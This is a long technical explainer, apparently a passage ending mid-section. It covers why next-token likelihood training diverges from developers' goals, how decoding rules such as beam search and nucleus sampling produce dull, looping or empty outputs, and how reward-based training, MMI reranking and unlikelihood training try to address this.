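# Why maximum-likelihood training can miss developers' goals in sequence models, and how reinforcement learning with custom rewards tries to fix it

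## What likelihood training optimises, and what a developer wants

A sequence model produces text, music or the written formula of a molecule one token at a time. A token is a small unit such as a word, part of a word, a note or a chemical symbol. The large language models behind chat assistants are the best-known kind of sequence model. Developers first train such a model on a large body of existing sequences, adjusting it to give high probability to the token that actually came next. This is called likelihood training, maximum-likelihood estimation or next-token prediction. Most developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces complete outputs, a person or a program scores each one with a number called a reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more probable.

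Developers use reinforcement learning because likelihood training aims for faithful imitation of the data, and they usually want something else or something more, such as a reply that keeps a conversation going, a summary without invented facts, or a program that runs. The gap between these goals depends on the data, how well the model fits them, and the rule that turns the model's probabilities into an output. Developers can easily mistake a problem caused by one of these factors for a problem caused by another.

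### The next-token loss

Any probability distribution over sequences breaks up into next-token probabilities. For a sequence $x = (x_1, \dots, x_T)$ the chain rule of probability gives

$$P(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the prefix, meaning all the tokens before position $t$. The identity is exact, and it makes an impossible bookkeeping problem manageable. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{470}$ possible texts of a hundred tokens, as Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, points out, and nobody could list a probability for each. A model instead outputs one list of 50,000 probabilities at each position. A hundred such lists fix the probability of every one of those texts.

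Training compares the lists with real sequences. For $N$ training sequences and a model with adjustable parameters $\theta$, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t} \log P_\theta\big(x^{(i)}_t \mid x^{(i)}_{<t}\big).$$

At each position, the inner sum counts only the probability the model gave to the token that occurred. A probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6, and the amount added grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

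Lowering this loss brings the model closer to the data in a precise sense. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a distribution $Q$ is from a distribution $P$:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, derive the link to the loss in a few lines. Put the data distribution $P$ first and the model $P_\theta$ second, and split the logarithm of the ratio:

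$$D(P \,\|\, P_\theta) = \sum_x P(x)\log P(x) \;-\; \sum_x P(x) \log P_\theta(x).$$

The first sum does not contain $\theta$, so training cannot change it. In the other sum, the chain rule turns $\log P_\theta(x)$ into a sum of next-token terms, and averaging those terms over the training sequences gives the loss above. The parameters that minimise the loss therefore also minimise the divergence from the data to the model. Supervised fine-tuning continues likelihood training on a smaller set of chosen examples. It uses the same loss, so it minimises the divergence from those examples to the model. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) writes out the fine-tuning case for pairs of prompts and replies.

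### What each direction of KL punishes

KL divergence depends on the order of its two arguments. For example, suppose that 30% of the replies to "What did you do at the weekend?" in the data are "Not much." and the other 70% are split evenly among 70 specific replies, such as "I repainted the kitchen." A perfect likelihood model gives "Not much." a probability of 30% and each specific reply a probability of 1%.

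The forward divergence, $D(\text{data} \,\|\, \text{model})$, is an average over the data, so it penalises omissions. A model that always answers "Not much." gives probability zero to 70 replies that people wrote, so its forward divergence is infinite. Adding nonsense increases the divergence much less. A model that copies the data nine times out of ten and otherwise produces gibberish has a forward divergence of only $\log(1/0.9)$, about 0.11.

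The reverse direction, $D(\text{model} \,\|\, \text{data})$, averages over what the model produces, so it penalises outputs that the data lack. The gibberish now makes the divergence infinite. For the model that always answers "Not much.", the divergence is only $\log(1/0.3)$, about 1.20, because that answer occurs in the data.

Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, stresses that both directions of the KL divergence reach their minimum when the model equals the data distribution, but favour different models when an exact fit is impossible. Minimising the forward direction then favours a model that covers all the data, even if it also produces some outputs nobody would write. The reverse direction favours a model that produces only the most common outputs. Huszár argues that the reverse direction is closer to what people want from generated text, since they judge a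 text by whether it looks natural. But he concedes that nobody can minimise it directly from a finite sample, because nearly every text the model might write has probability zero under that sample.

Likelihood training thus pushes models towards coverage, and real models do spread probability onto unlikely words. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) suggests that this happens because developers often train on each text only once, so every training step brings new material and a model keeps its loss down by reserving some probability for words it has not yet seen in that context.

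### From probabilities to a reply

During training, the model always predicts the next token from a prefix of real text. Even if it gives a low probability to the fourth word of a sentence, it receives the true fourth word before predicting the fifth. Researchers call this teacher forcing. Aboulalaâ notes that it lets a transformer, the usual design for language models, process all positions of a text at once. In use, there is no true text to supply the prefix, so the model adds each token it produces to the prefix and predicts the next token from the result.

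The model outputs only probabilities, so a separate rule has to pick each token. This is called decoding, and the choice of rule can greatly change the model's behaviour without changing its parameters.

- Random sampling draws each token with exactly the probability the model gives it. By the chain rule, whole outputs then also appear with exactly the model's probabilities. In the weekend example the perfect likelihood model answers "Not much." 30% of the time.
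- Temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. Each probability $p$ becomes proportional to $p^{1/T}$, so a temperature $T$ below 1 favours tokens that were already likely.
- Truncation deletes unlikely tokens before the draw. The common version, top-p or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.95.
- Greedy choice takes the most probable token at every step.
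- Beam search keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial outputs, extends each of them by a token, and again keeps the best. It is an approximate search for the mode, the single most probable complete output.

Greedy choice does not always find the mode. Suppose 40 of the 70 specific replies begin with "I". The most probable first token is "I", at 40%, so greedy choice picks it and never produces "Not much." A beam search that keeps two partial replies does find "Not much." Any rule that finds the mode makes the model give that answer every time, although it appears less than a third of the time in the training data.

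A low temperature has a similar effect. If we treat each whole reply as a single token, a temperature of 0.6 raises the share of "Not much." from 30% to about 81%. A temperature of 0.6 is ordinary; according to Aboulalaâ, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reports using it for its own web interface.

The mode is also atypical. Aboulalaâ illustrates this with a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. The most probable sequence of a hundred tosses is all heads, but it turns up only about once in 38,000 attempts, and a normal run contains around ten tails. The most probable text is similarly unusual, because it is more predictable than what people write. Beam search still suits tasks such as machine translation, where the input largely determines the output. Conversational systems no longer use it, and in 2026 they normally sample with a temperature and top-p truncation. Some leading models no longer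 let users change these settings.

### The developer's goal as a reward

A developer's goal is normally a property of the complete output. Whether a reply keeps a conversation alive, or a proof is valid, depends on all the tokens together, and often no single token is to blame for a failure. One can express such a goal as a function $r(x, y)$ that gives a number to the reply $y$ for the prompt $x$. The expected-reward objective is the average of that number over the model's own replies:

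$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big].$$

The next-token loss is an average over existing texts, and Baptista and colleagues point out that computing it requires no generation. Expected reward is instead an average over the model's own outputs, so training has to keep generating new samples. It typically uses a policy-gradient method, which makes sampled outputs more or less probable according to their reward. Generating the samples takes a lot of computation, but the reward can come from anything that yields a number, including a human judgement or the result of running a program.

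If specific replies to the weekend question get a reward of 1, and "Not much." and gibberish get 0, then sampling from the perfect likelihood model gets an average reward of 0.7, while always choosing its most likely reply gets 0. The table compares five possible models.

| The model's replies | Expected reward | D(data ‖ model) | D(model ‖ data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same proportions as the data | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
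| As the data nine times in ten, otherwise gibberish | 0.63 | 0.11 | infinite |
| Always "Not much." | 0 | infinite | 1.20 |
| The 70 specific replies, equally often | 1 | infinite | 0.36 |
| One specific reply, every time | 1 | infinite | 4.61 |

The models in the last two rows both get the maximum reward, although most people would call the one with 70 replies much better than the one that always says it repainted the kitchen. Any other mixture of specific replies gets the maximum too. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that whenever the reward is either 0 or 1 and more than one output earns 1, the objective has the same value for every model whose outputs always earn 1.

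How the training runs then determines which of the tied models it produces. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) analyse an idealised version of the training in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*. They find that the model drifts towards few outputs even when the rewards are equal, because a slightly more probable output also receives a larger update.

A better reward function would not remove the difficulty. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) observe that the expected-reward optimum puts probability only on the best-scoring outputs, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. They attribute this to a change in the model's purpose. A generative model should reproduce a varied range of outputs, whereas a policy (in reinforcement learning, a rule for choosing actions) only has to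 choose the best one. Choosing the best output may be enough for an arithmetic question, but it is clearly not enough for small talk.

The usual remedy is the KL penalty, which penalises a model for moving away from the likelihood-trained starting model. The distances in the right-hand column suggest why this helps. If the starting model matches the data, the 70-reply model is 0.36 away from it and the one-reply model is 4.61 away. The two models earn the same reward, so even a small penalty gives the more varied one the higher score.

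### Three separate ways to miss the goal

In the weekend example, likelihood training fails because the data differ from what the developer wants. Even a perfect likelihood model is generic 30% of the time, because the people who wrote the data were. A larger model or a longer training run cannot help, since a better fit only brings the share closer to 30%. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) made the same complaint on a larger scale in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT. They wrote that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. The same mismatch applies to truth. As Aboulalaâ puts it, no term in the loss refers to the world, so training teaches the model to give high probability to false sentences that people often write.

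This kind of failure does not by itself justify reinforcement learning. If a developer deletes every "Not much." from the data and continues likelihood training, a model that fits the remaining data perfectly gives the 70 specific replies equally often, with full reward and full variety. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) argue in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* that supervised learning can learn coherence, accuracy or safety, but optimises them directly only if the data represent them well enough. The case for a reward is strongest when good examples are scarce and judging an output is easier than writing one.

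Another cause is that the loss ignores how much an error matters. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) contrasts making up a fact with choosing the wrong word from a set of synonyms. Suppose the true text reads "The shop is closed." One model divides its probability evenly between "closed" and "shut", and another between "closed" and "open". Both have a loss of 0.69 on that token, although only the second could mislead people about whether the shop is open. This problem arises only when a model fits the data imperfectly, as all real models do.

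It also makes the loss an unreliable guide to success at a task. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models on a graph-reasoning task and measured how often at least one of several sampled answers was right. That success rate could fall even while the model's KL divergence from the data kept improving. Coverage predicted success better. It is roughly whether the model gives each good answer enough probability for a limited number of samples to find it. They also prove that next-token prediction tends to produce good coverage, provided that the data contain good answers. The weekend model has good coverage, since three random samples include at least one specific reply 97% of the time. A reward can then be used to pick out the good answers that a likelihood-trained model already produces.

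The remaining cause is that training conditions differ from use. The loss weights each prefix by how often it occurs in real text, so a prefix that never occurs there has no weight. Once a model has written something strange, it is predicting from a kind of prefix that was absent from training, and Huszár describes how such models of his time then tended to drift into seemingly random text. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. The risk grows with length. If implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step, as Aboulalaâ supposes, pure sampling is practically certain to draw at least one over 500 tokens. Truncated sampling exists largely to prevent such draws. Reward training avoids the mismatch in prefixes because the model trains on text that it wrote itself.

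Choosing the most probable output is another difference between training and use, and its symptoms are easy to confuse with those of poor data. A chatbot that keeps replying "Not much." may have learned from dull conversations, or it may have learned from fairly lively ones but choose its replies by beam search. Developers could distinguish the two causes by counting generic replies in the training data, in random samples from the model and in its deployed output.

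## Why likelihood-trained models gave generic replies, 2015 to 2020

Around 2015 several groups trained chatbots directly on millions of recorded exchanges, and the replies were grammatical but mostly uninformative. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, trained a model on 20 million pairs of lines from film subtitles and chose its replies by beam search. Its top answer to "What are you doing?", "What is your name?" and "How old are you?" was "I don't know." Four stock phrases, including "Oh my god," made up 32% of all replies in their subtitle experiments.

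Li and colleagues suspected that the likelihood objective caused the generic replies. Over the next five years, other researchers tested this idea, mostly on translation and longer texts, and came to attribute much of the problem to the practice of searching for the most probable output.

### Why one dull reply beats many good ones

"How old are you?" has dozens of sensible answers, and a likelihood-trained model has to divide its probability among them. "I don't know." fits that question and almost any other, and because it is a single string, its probability isn't divided. In the weekend example, 70% of the replies were specific, but each had a probability of only 1%, so "Not much." was the most likely reply at 30%.

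The Stanford dissertation *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) explains that dull replies are all dull in much the same way, while interesting ones differ from each other. To be the most likely reply, a dull phrase therefore only has to be more common than each individual alternative, even if it is rare overall. Only 0.45% of the sentences in the subtitle data contained "I don't know", though the share was presumably higher after a direct question.

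Li and colleagues still found specific answers, "My name is Robert." and "Twenty-five.", further down the list of candidates that beam search had kept. The average log-probability per token was −0.79 for "I don't know." and −1.64 for "Twenty-five."

In *Why Do Neural Dialog Systems Generate Short and Meaningless Replies?*, Wei, Lu and colleagues (2017) tested this explanation in machine translation, where the input normally determines the output and the same kind of model works well. They altered the translation task to mimic a conversation, in which one input has many equally plausible outputs. The translation system then began to produce short sentences with little meaning. This is fairly direct evidence that the spread of plausible answers in the data matters, since the same type of model and loss had worked well for ordinary translation.

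In *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?*, Jiang and de Rijke (2018) list three explanations from earlier work for generic replies: the likelihood objective, too little randomness inside the model, and the prompt having too little influence on the later words of a reply. They add a fourth, over-confidence. In the replies they plotted, the probability of the top token tended to rise as the reply went on, which they interpreted as a snowball effect. They proposed a training penalty on over-confident predictions but had not tested it on dull replies.

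### Scoring replies by mutual information

Li and colleagues' remedy was to ask how much a reply has to do with its prompt. For a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$, the quantity

$$\log \frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)P(y)} = \log P(y \mid x) - \log P(y)$$

measures how much more probable the reply becomes once the prompt is known. It is called pointwise mutual information, and choosing the reply that maximises it is the maximum mutual information (MMI) rule. Li and colleagues added a weight $\lambda$ to control how hard the rule punishes replies that are common everywhere:

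$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \big\{ \log P(y \mid x) - \lambda \log P(y) \big\}.$$

With $\lambda = 0$ this is the ordinary search for the most probable reply. Suppose now that "Not much." makes up 20% of replies to all prompts taken together, and "I repainted the kitchen." one in 10,000. A weight of 0.5 gives these scores:

| Reply to the weekend question | Probability given the question | Overall frequency | Log-probability | MMI score |
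|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not much." | 30% | 20% | −1.20 | −0.40 |
| "I repainted the kitchen." | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | −4.61 | 0 |
| A garbled sentence | 1 in a million | 1 in a trillion | −13.8 | 0 |

The kitchen reply scores higher than "Not much.", as it does for any weight above about 0.45. The last row shows that a garbled sentence can score as well as a good reply, because subtracting $\log P(y)$ penalises whatever is common, and fluent sentences are more common than broken ones. Li and colleagues got ungrammatical output this way, so they applied the penalty only to the first few words. They reasoned that the opening of a reply largely determines the rest, and that the grammar tended to break down late in the sentence.

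Bayes' theorem gives another form of the same rule. Since $\log P(y) = \log P(y \mid x) + \log P(x) - \log P(x \mid y)$, one can substitute for $\log P(y)$ and drop the term in $\log P(x)$, which is the same for every reply. What remains is

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \big\{ (1-\lambda)\log P(y \mid x) + \lambda \log P(x \mid y) \big\}.$$

The new term measures how well one could guess the prompt from the reply. For someone who overhears the reply, "Not much." makes the weekend question only 1.5 times as likely as before, while "I repainted the kitchen." makes it 100 times as likely.

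Nobody can compute $P(x \mid y)$ before the reply is finished, so Li and colleagues used this form to rerank complete candidates:

1. Run beam search with 200 partial replies and keep every reply that reaches its end within 20 tokens.
2. Train another model on the same conversations with prompts and replies swapped, and use it to get the probability of the prompt given each candidate.
3. Add up the two log-probabilities and a bonus for length, with weights tuned on separate conversations, and output the candidate with the highest total.

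On Twitter conversations, reranking raised the BLEU score from 4.31 to 5.22. BLEU measures how many short word sequences a text shares with reference texts written by people, on a scale up to 100. The number of distinct two-word sequences, divided by the number of generated words, rose from 0.107 to 0.270. On subtitles, the subtraction form did better than reranking, scoring 1.74 BLEU against 1.44, with a baseline of 1.28. Li and colleagues explain that the candidate replies there were so uniformly dull that reranking them could do little.

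Human judges compared 1,000 pairs of Twitter replies and favoured the reranked ones by a modest average margin of 0.11 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.14). The test somewhat favoured the method, because judges were told to prefer specific replies and the conversations were selected partly for being interesting. An older phrase-based translation system produced even more varied wording but lost to the reranked model by 0.29, so variety alone did not make judges prefer a system. In *Generating Informative and Diverse Conversational Responses via Adversarial Information Maximization*, Zhang, Galley and colleagues (2018) later separated informativeness from diversity, which MMI had treated as one property. A chatbot that rotates between "I haven't a clue" and "I couldn't tell you" is varied but uninformative, while one that always says "I like music" is informative but not varied.

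Li and colleagues never trained a model on mutual information, despite the word "objective" in their paper's title. They trained both of their models on likelihood in the ordinary way and used the new formula only to choose replies, because retraining for every value of $\lambda$ would have taken too long. Zhang and colleagues object that such a rule only reweights existing candidates and doesn't make the model write more informative ones. This is a fair complaint about the method, but it also weakens the case against likelihood training, because reranking can only recover specific replies that the likelihood-trained model has already given a reasonable probability.

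In the same tables, greedy choice also did better than the baseline, with higher BLEU (4.51) and more variety (0.148), although it searches for the most probable reply much less thoroughly than a beam of 200. Li and colleagues knew that random sampling would also increase variety, but preferred to find a proper objective and optimise it exactly rather than add noise to an inadequate one.

### The most probable translation is often nothing at all

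Beam search only approximates the mode, so the true mode could still have been a good output that the search kept missing. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) settled this for machine translation by finding the mode exactly. Adding a token can never raise a translation's log-probability, so once a partial translation scores below a complete one, no continuation of it can be the mode. Stahlberg and Byrne first used beam search to get a complete translation, then explored all the others branch by branch, abandoning each branch as soon as its score fell below that of the best complete translation found so far.

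A model translated 2,169 English news sentences into German. Beam search with ten partial translations failed to find the model's most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences and got a BLEU score of 30.3. Exact search always found it but got a score of only 2.1. The most probable translation was the empty string for 51.8% of all source sentences and for close to 100% of those with more than 40 tokens. For a larger model, the overall share was 25.8%.

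Suppose a good translation has 30 tokens, and the model gives each a probability of 0.7. The whole translation then has a probability of about 1 in 44,000. An empty translation consists of only the token that marks the end of the sentence. If the model gives that token a probability of 1 in 10,000 at the start, the empty translation is more than four times as likely as the good one.

Forbidding the empty string did not solve the problem. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source, exact search returned many that were barely longer than the limit. Dividing each translation's score by its length fixed the lengths, but on the subset of sentences where they could run exact search, it still scored slightly lower than plain beam search (36.4 versus 37.0). They concluded that translation systems worked only because they made the right amount of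 search error, and they called it a massive failure of the models that the most likely translation could be empty.

Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, disputed that reading. They argue that the mode is only one of an enormous number of possible outputs, so it is weak evidence about the distribution as a whole. A short mode does not imply that the model underestimates the average length of a translation. They trained models to translate German, Sinhala and Nepali to and from English, drew random samples, and compared them with human translations on sentence length, word frequencies and word order. In most cases the samples matched the human translations reasonably well, while beam search output deviated from the human translations and was usually too short.

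They also measured how spread out the distributions were. For sentences similar to the training data, 1,000 samples covered on average between 16% and 58% of the probability, depending on the language pair. For test sentences from other domains in Sinhala and Nepali, the figure was below 1%. The empty string appeared among the 1,000 samples for between 3% and 33% of the inputs, and in those cases it appeared about once. So the empty string may well be the most probable single output even though it is rarely sampled.

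In place of the mode, Eikema and Aziz recommend minimum Bayes risk decoding, an older rule that chooses the output with the highest expected similarity to everything else the model might say. In their version one draws $S = 30$ samples $y^{(1)}, \dots, y^{(S)}$ and picks the sample $h$ that maximises

$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} u\big(y^{(s)}, h\big),$$

where $u$ is a measure of similarity between two translations. An empty string resembles none of the other samples, so it loses. The usual search for the mode is a special case in which $u$ is 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else, a strange standard for translation, where many different sentences are acceptable.

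Their results don't rule out faults in the models, though. They scored translations with METEOR, another measure of overlap with human references. On the test domains, their rule beat beam search for Sinhala and Nepali by 26.0 to 24.3, but lost for German by 34.4 to 37.1. A single random sample for German scored only 23.6. A flat distribution also explains why the mode is rare but not why it is so bad, since the most likely of thousands of good translations should itself be good. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) agrees that a model should be judged by its whole distribution, but treats the causes of bad modes as an open question that flatness does not settle.

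### Loops, gibberish and nucleus sampling

The problem with modes was more visible in longer texts. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave the openings of web documents to GPT-2 Large, a 762-million-parameter model that OpenAI had trained on web pages. They let it write up to 200 tokens and collected 5,000 passages for each decoding rule. When asked to continue a news story about unicorns, the model repeated the name of a Mexican university under beam search. Under pure sampling, it wrote nonsense about Bolivian cattle that say "Lunch, marge." With a beam of 64 or more, it tended to stop immediately, the same failure as the empty translation.

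The table gives the main results. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a low value means the model gave the text high probability. Loops are passages that end with the same phrase at least three times in a row. HUSE measures how hard the text is to tell from human writing, using human ratings and the model's probabilities. Higher HUSE scores are better.

| Source of the text | Perplexity | Passages ending in a loop | HUSE |
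|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.38 | 0.28% | |
| Greedy choice | 1.50 | 73.66% | |
| Beam search, 16 partial texts | 1.48 | 28.94% | |
| Pure sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% | 0.67 |
| Sampling at temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66% | 0.79 |
| Top 40 tokens only | 6.88 | 0.78% | 0.19 |
| Top 640 tokens only | 13.82 | 0.28% | 0.94 |
| Nucleus sampling, threshold 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% | 0.97 |

Greedy choice and beam search produce text that is far too predictable. Drawing on the study of conversation, Holtzman and colleagues suggest that human writing keeps using less probable words because people avoid stating the obvious. They conjecture that larger models with the same training would not help. People do seem to avoid stating the obvious, but human writing could differ from the most probable text even if they didn't. The coin from the previous section almost never produces its most probable run, all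 heads, and this is due to chance alone. The coin example doesn't explain why generated text gets stuck in loops. Holtzman and colleagues found that each repetition of a phrase raised the probability of the next one, and this held for the vast majority of phrases they tried, including random ones, so greedy choice has little chance of leaving a loop once it has entered one.

Pure sampling has a different problem, which does come from the likelihood-trained model. If the model matched human text exactly, its samples would on average be as predictable as human text, but their perplexity is nearly twice as high. Holtzman and colleagues attribute this to an unreliable tail of tens of thousands of tokens that each have a tiny probability but together come up too often.

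Nucleus sampling, the top-p rule from the previous section, cuts off this tail and rescales the remaining probabilities to total 1. The number of tokens it keeps depends on the context. After "The capital of France is", a model may give "Paris" a probability of 97%, so a nucleus with threshold 0.95 contains only that word. After "She bought a", the nucleus may contain hundreds of words. The older rule of keeping a fixed number of tokens, say 40, would allow 39 mostly wrong words after the first phrase and exclude good ones after the second.

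The truncation method is still in use, but its HUSE scores need a small caveat. Truncation gives zero probability to most texts people write, which would have pushed the scores close to 0, so Holtzman and colleagues mixed some of the untruncated distribution back in before computing the scores.

Later theory partly explains why. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, prove that discarding all tokens below some probability can guarantee that every token drawn has a nonzero true probability. If a model never overstates a token's probability by more than 0.001, any token it rates above 0.001 must have some true chance of occurring in that context. The guarantee covers only whether people would ever write the token there, so it doesn't rule out generic replies such as "Not much," which people do write.

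### Text GANs lose to a temperature setting

Other researchers blamed exposure bias, the mismatch between training on real prefixes and generating from the model's own. They proposed using generative adversarial networks (GANs), a method from image generation that trains two models against each other. A discriminator learns to tell real text from generated text, and a generator learns to produce text that the discriminator classifies as real. The generator trains on its own output, so the mismatch disappears. Because text consists of discrete tokens, most text GANs trained the generator with a policy gradient, using the discriminator's output as the reward.

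Early papers on text GANs reported better samples than likelihood training produced. In *Language GANs Falling Short*, Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018) noticed that most of these comparisons measured quality and ignored variety, so a model that repeated one good sentence would have won them. They demonstrated this on artificial text from a known source, where one can compute exactly how plausible each generated text is. On the usual measure, where lower is better, the GANs in earlier papers had scored between 6.91 and 8.74. A likelihood-trained model scored 9.40 with pure sampling, 5.50 at a temperature of 0.4, and 4.58 at a temperature near zero, where it repeats a single sequence.

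Caccia and colleagues therefore ran each model at many temperatures, plotted quality against variety, and compared the quality of the models' text at the same level of variety. Likelihood training beat the GANs trained with policy gradients everywhere on the curve, for both artificial text and news. It also took less tuning, with 50 configurations tried for the likelihood model and 300 for their own GAN. On news text at a temperature of 0.8, the likelihood model shared more five-word sequences with real articles than LeakGAN, a leading text GAN, did (a BLEU score of 0.32 on a scale up to 1, against 0.27). Its outputs also overlapped less with each other (0.41 against 0.51). Two independent follow-up studies reached the same conclusion.

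Caccia and colleagues conclude that exposure bias did less harm than the difficulties of GAN training, even in long texts, where exposure bias should matter most. They also found that a generator's entropy, a measure of how spread out its probabilities are, dropped sharply as soon as adversarial training began. Much of the apparent gain in quality could thus have come from reduced variety, which lowering the sampling temperature also produces, without adversarial training.

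There is some reason to doubt the automatic scores, because Caccia and colleagues reported that samples became reliably good only at temperatures so low that their BLEU score was twice that of real text. The result also provides little evidence about rewards in general, because a discriminator rewards text for looking like the data. Ideally, GAN training produces a generator that matches the data distribution, which likelihood training already aims to do by a different method.

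### Unlikelihood training

The best case for blaming the loss comes from Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*. Sampling hides repetition, they argue, but leaves the model's faulty probabilities as they were. They kept the likelihood loss and added a penalty for probability in the wrong place. At each position $t$ the loss becomes

$$-\log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{c \in C_t} \log\big(1 - P_\theta(c \mid x_{<t})\big),$$

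where $C_t$ contains the tokens that have already appeared in the text, except the correct next one, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. A repeated token with a probability of 0.01 adds about 0.01 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.9 adds 2.3.

This version still uses only real prefixes, so Welleck and colleagues added a sequence-level version. The model continues a passage by 100 tokens, and the penalty applies to each token that is part of a phrase repeated within that continuation. Half of the updates used this penalty and half used the ordinary loss, and 1,500 updates were enough.

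"Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training" tests its method on Wikipedia articles, measuring the share of four-word sequences in a continuation that repeat an earlier one. Human-written text scores 0.006. The likelihood-trained model scored 0.442 with greedy choice and 0.523 with beam search. The token-level penalty lowered these scores to 0.283 and 0.336, and adding the sequence-level penalty lowered them further, to 0.058 and 0.013. Perplexity on real text rose only slightly, from 25.64 to 26.72. The paper's most useful finding is probably that two models can have almost the same likelihood loss and write very different text.

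Crowdworkers preferred the new model to the likelihood baseline in 82% of comparisons when both used beam search. They preferred it to the baseline with nucleus sampling in 59% of comparisons, but that result was not statistically significant. A smaller group of language researchers preferred the new model in 83% of comparisons.

*A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) criticises the token-level penalty for raising the probability of irrelevant tokens, meaning those that are neither correct nor repeated. Welleck and colleagues' own derivation shows that this happens because, with $\alpha = 1$, the update pushes up all other tokens in the vocabulary, sensible or not, once a repeated token holds more than half of the probability.

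Developers who insist on greedy choice or beam search have good reason to change the likelihood loss, because it fits the whole distribution and gives no special weight to getting the top token right. Those willing to sample have much less reason, since Holtzman and colleagues' sampled text loops no more often than human text. Welleck and colleagues blame the likelihood objective itself. One of their arguments is that the model's top prediction was a word from the preceding 128 words 62% of the time, against 49% for the actual next word in human text. But top predictions are modes too, so they can be more repetitive than the data even when the model's probabilities are right. In the weekend example, a perfect model's top prediction is "Not much." every time, although that reply makes up only 30% of the data.

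However, *Straight to the Gradient* (2021) reports that sampling methods fail to produce good text in directed tasks, where the output has to follow closely from an input, as in translation or summarisation. Single samples also scored poorly in Eikema and Aziz's German translations.

### How much came from data, loss and decoding

No experiment from these years measured how much each cause contributed to the dull replies, and the shares differ by symptom. Decoding seems to account for most of the loops and empty translations, since both are common when developers search for the most probable output and rare in random samples from the same models. It probably also accounts for much of "I don't know", because 32% of replies is far above any rate in the subtitles. This is an inference, since Li and colleagues did not report what their model produced under random sampling. The chat assistants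 of 2026 do sample, so their sameness needs another explanation, and reward training is a good part of it.

The training loss was also responsible, though to a lesser extent. Pure sampling from GPT-2 produced incoherent text because likelihood training had left too much probability in the tail of unlikely tokens. The tendency to continue a loop once it starts is also a flaw in the models. Exposure bias may make both problems worse, though the GAN comparison suggests that removing it brought little benefit at the time.

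The remaining generic replies come from the data, and better decoding can't remove them. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020) describes Meena, a chatbot trained on 40 billion words of social media conversation, and scores replies on whether they make sense and whether they are specific. People scored very high on making sense and significantly lower on being specific. Even with perfect sampling, a model that imitates people perfectly will be vague as often as they are.

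Temperature and truncation only make the output more or less typical of what the model learned. MMI and minimum Bayes risk decoding can do more because they also use something the developer supplies. For MMI this is a weighted preference for specific replies, and for minimum Bayes risk decoding it is a measure of similarity. A developer could also rank candidates by any outside score, such as whether users keep talking. But ranking works only if the model already produces good candidates often enough, and every reply requires extra computation to generate candidates that are discarded.

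*A Neural Conversational Model* (2015), by Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, introduced one of the chatbots that Li and colleagues set out to improve on. Vinyals and Le wrote that predicting the next step does not capture the aim of human communication, which is usually longer-term and based on exchanging information. A model may give a lively reply a high probability because people often write it, but that probability doesn't measure whether the conversation was still going ten turns later. Researchers have to measure that separately, and they began to do so in 2016 with hand-written rewards for dialogue.

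## Training on whole sequences instead of next tokens, from 2015

Developers can train a model on a reward for a whole conversation only if they can adjust its parameters to increase that reward. The method for doing this entered text generation through translation, summarisation and image captioning, where researchers already scored complete outputs. In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) criticised likelihood training for two reasons. The first, which they called exposure bias, is that the model learns to continue prefixes from the training data but in use must continue prefixes it generated itself. The second is that the loss scores one word at a time, while researchers judge a translation or summary as a whole, with metrics such as BLEU.

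Training on a reward deals with both problems at once, which made it attractive but also made it hard to tell which problem had mattered. Later tests suggest that exposure bias is often small, with some important exceptions.

### How one slip could spoil a text

Suppose a model picks a bad token 1% of the time. The chance of at least one bad token in 100 is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%. How much this matters depends on what happens afterward. If the model recovers at once, a text of 100 tokens contains one bad token on average. If every token after the first bad one is also bad, the average is 37. Ranzato and colleagues expected errors to build up quickly.

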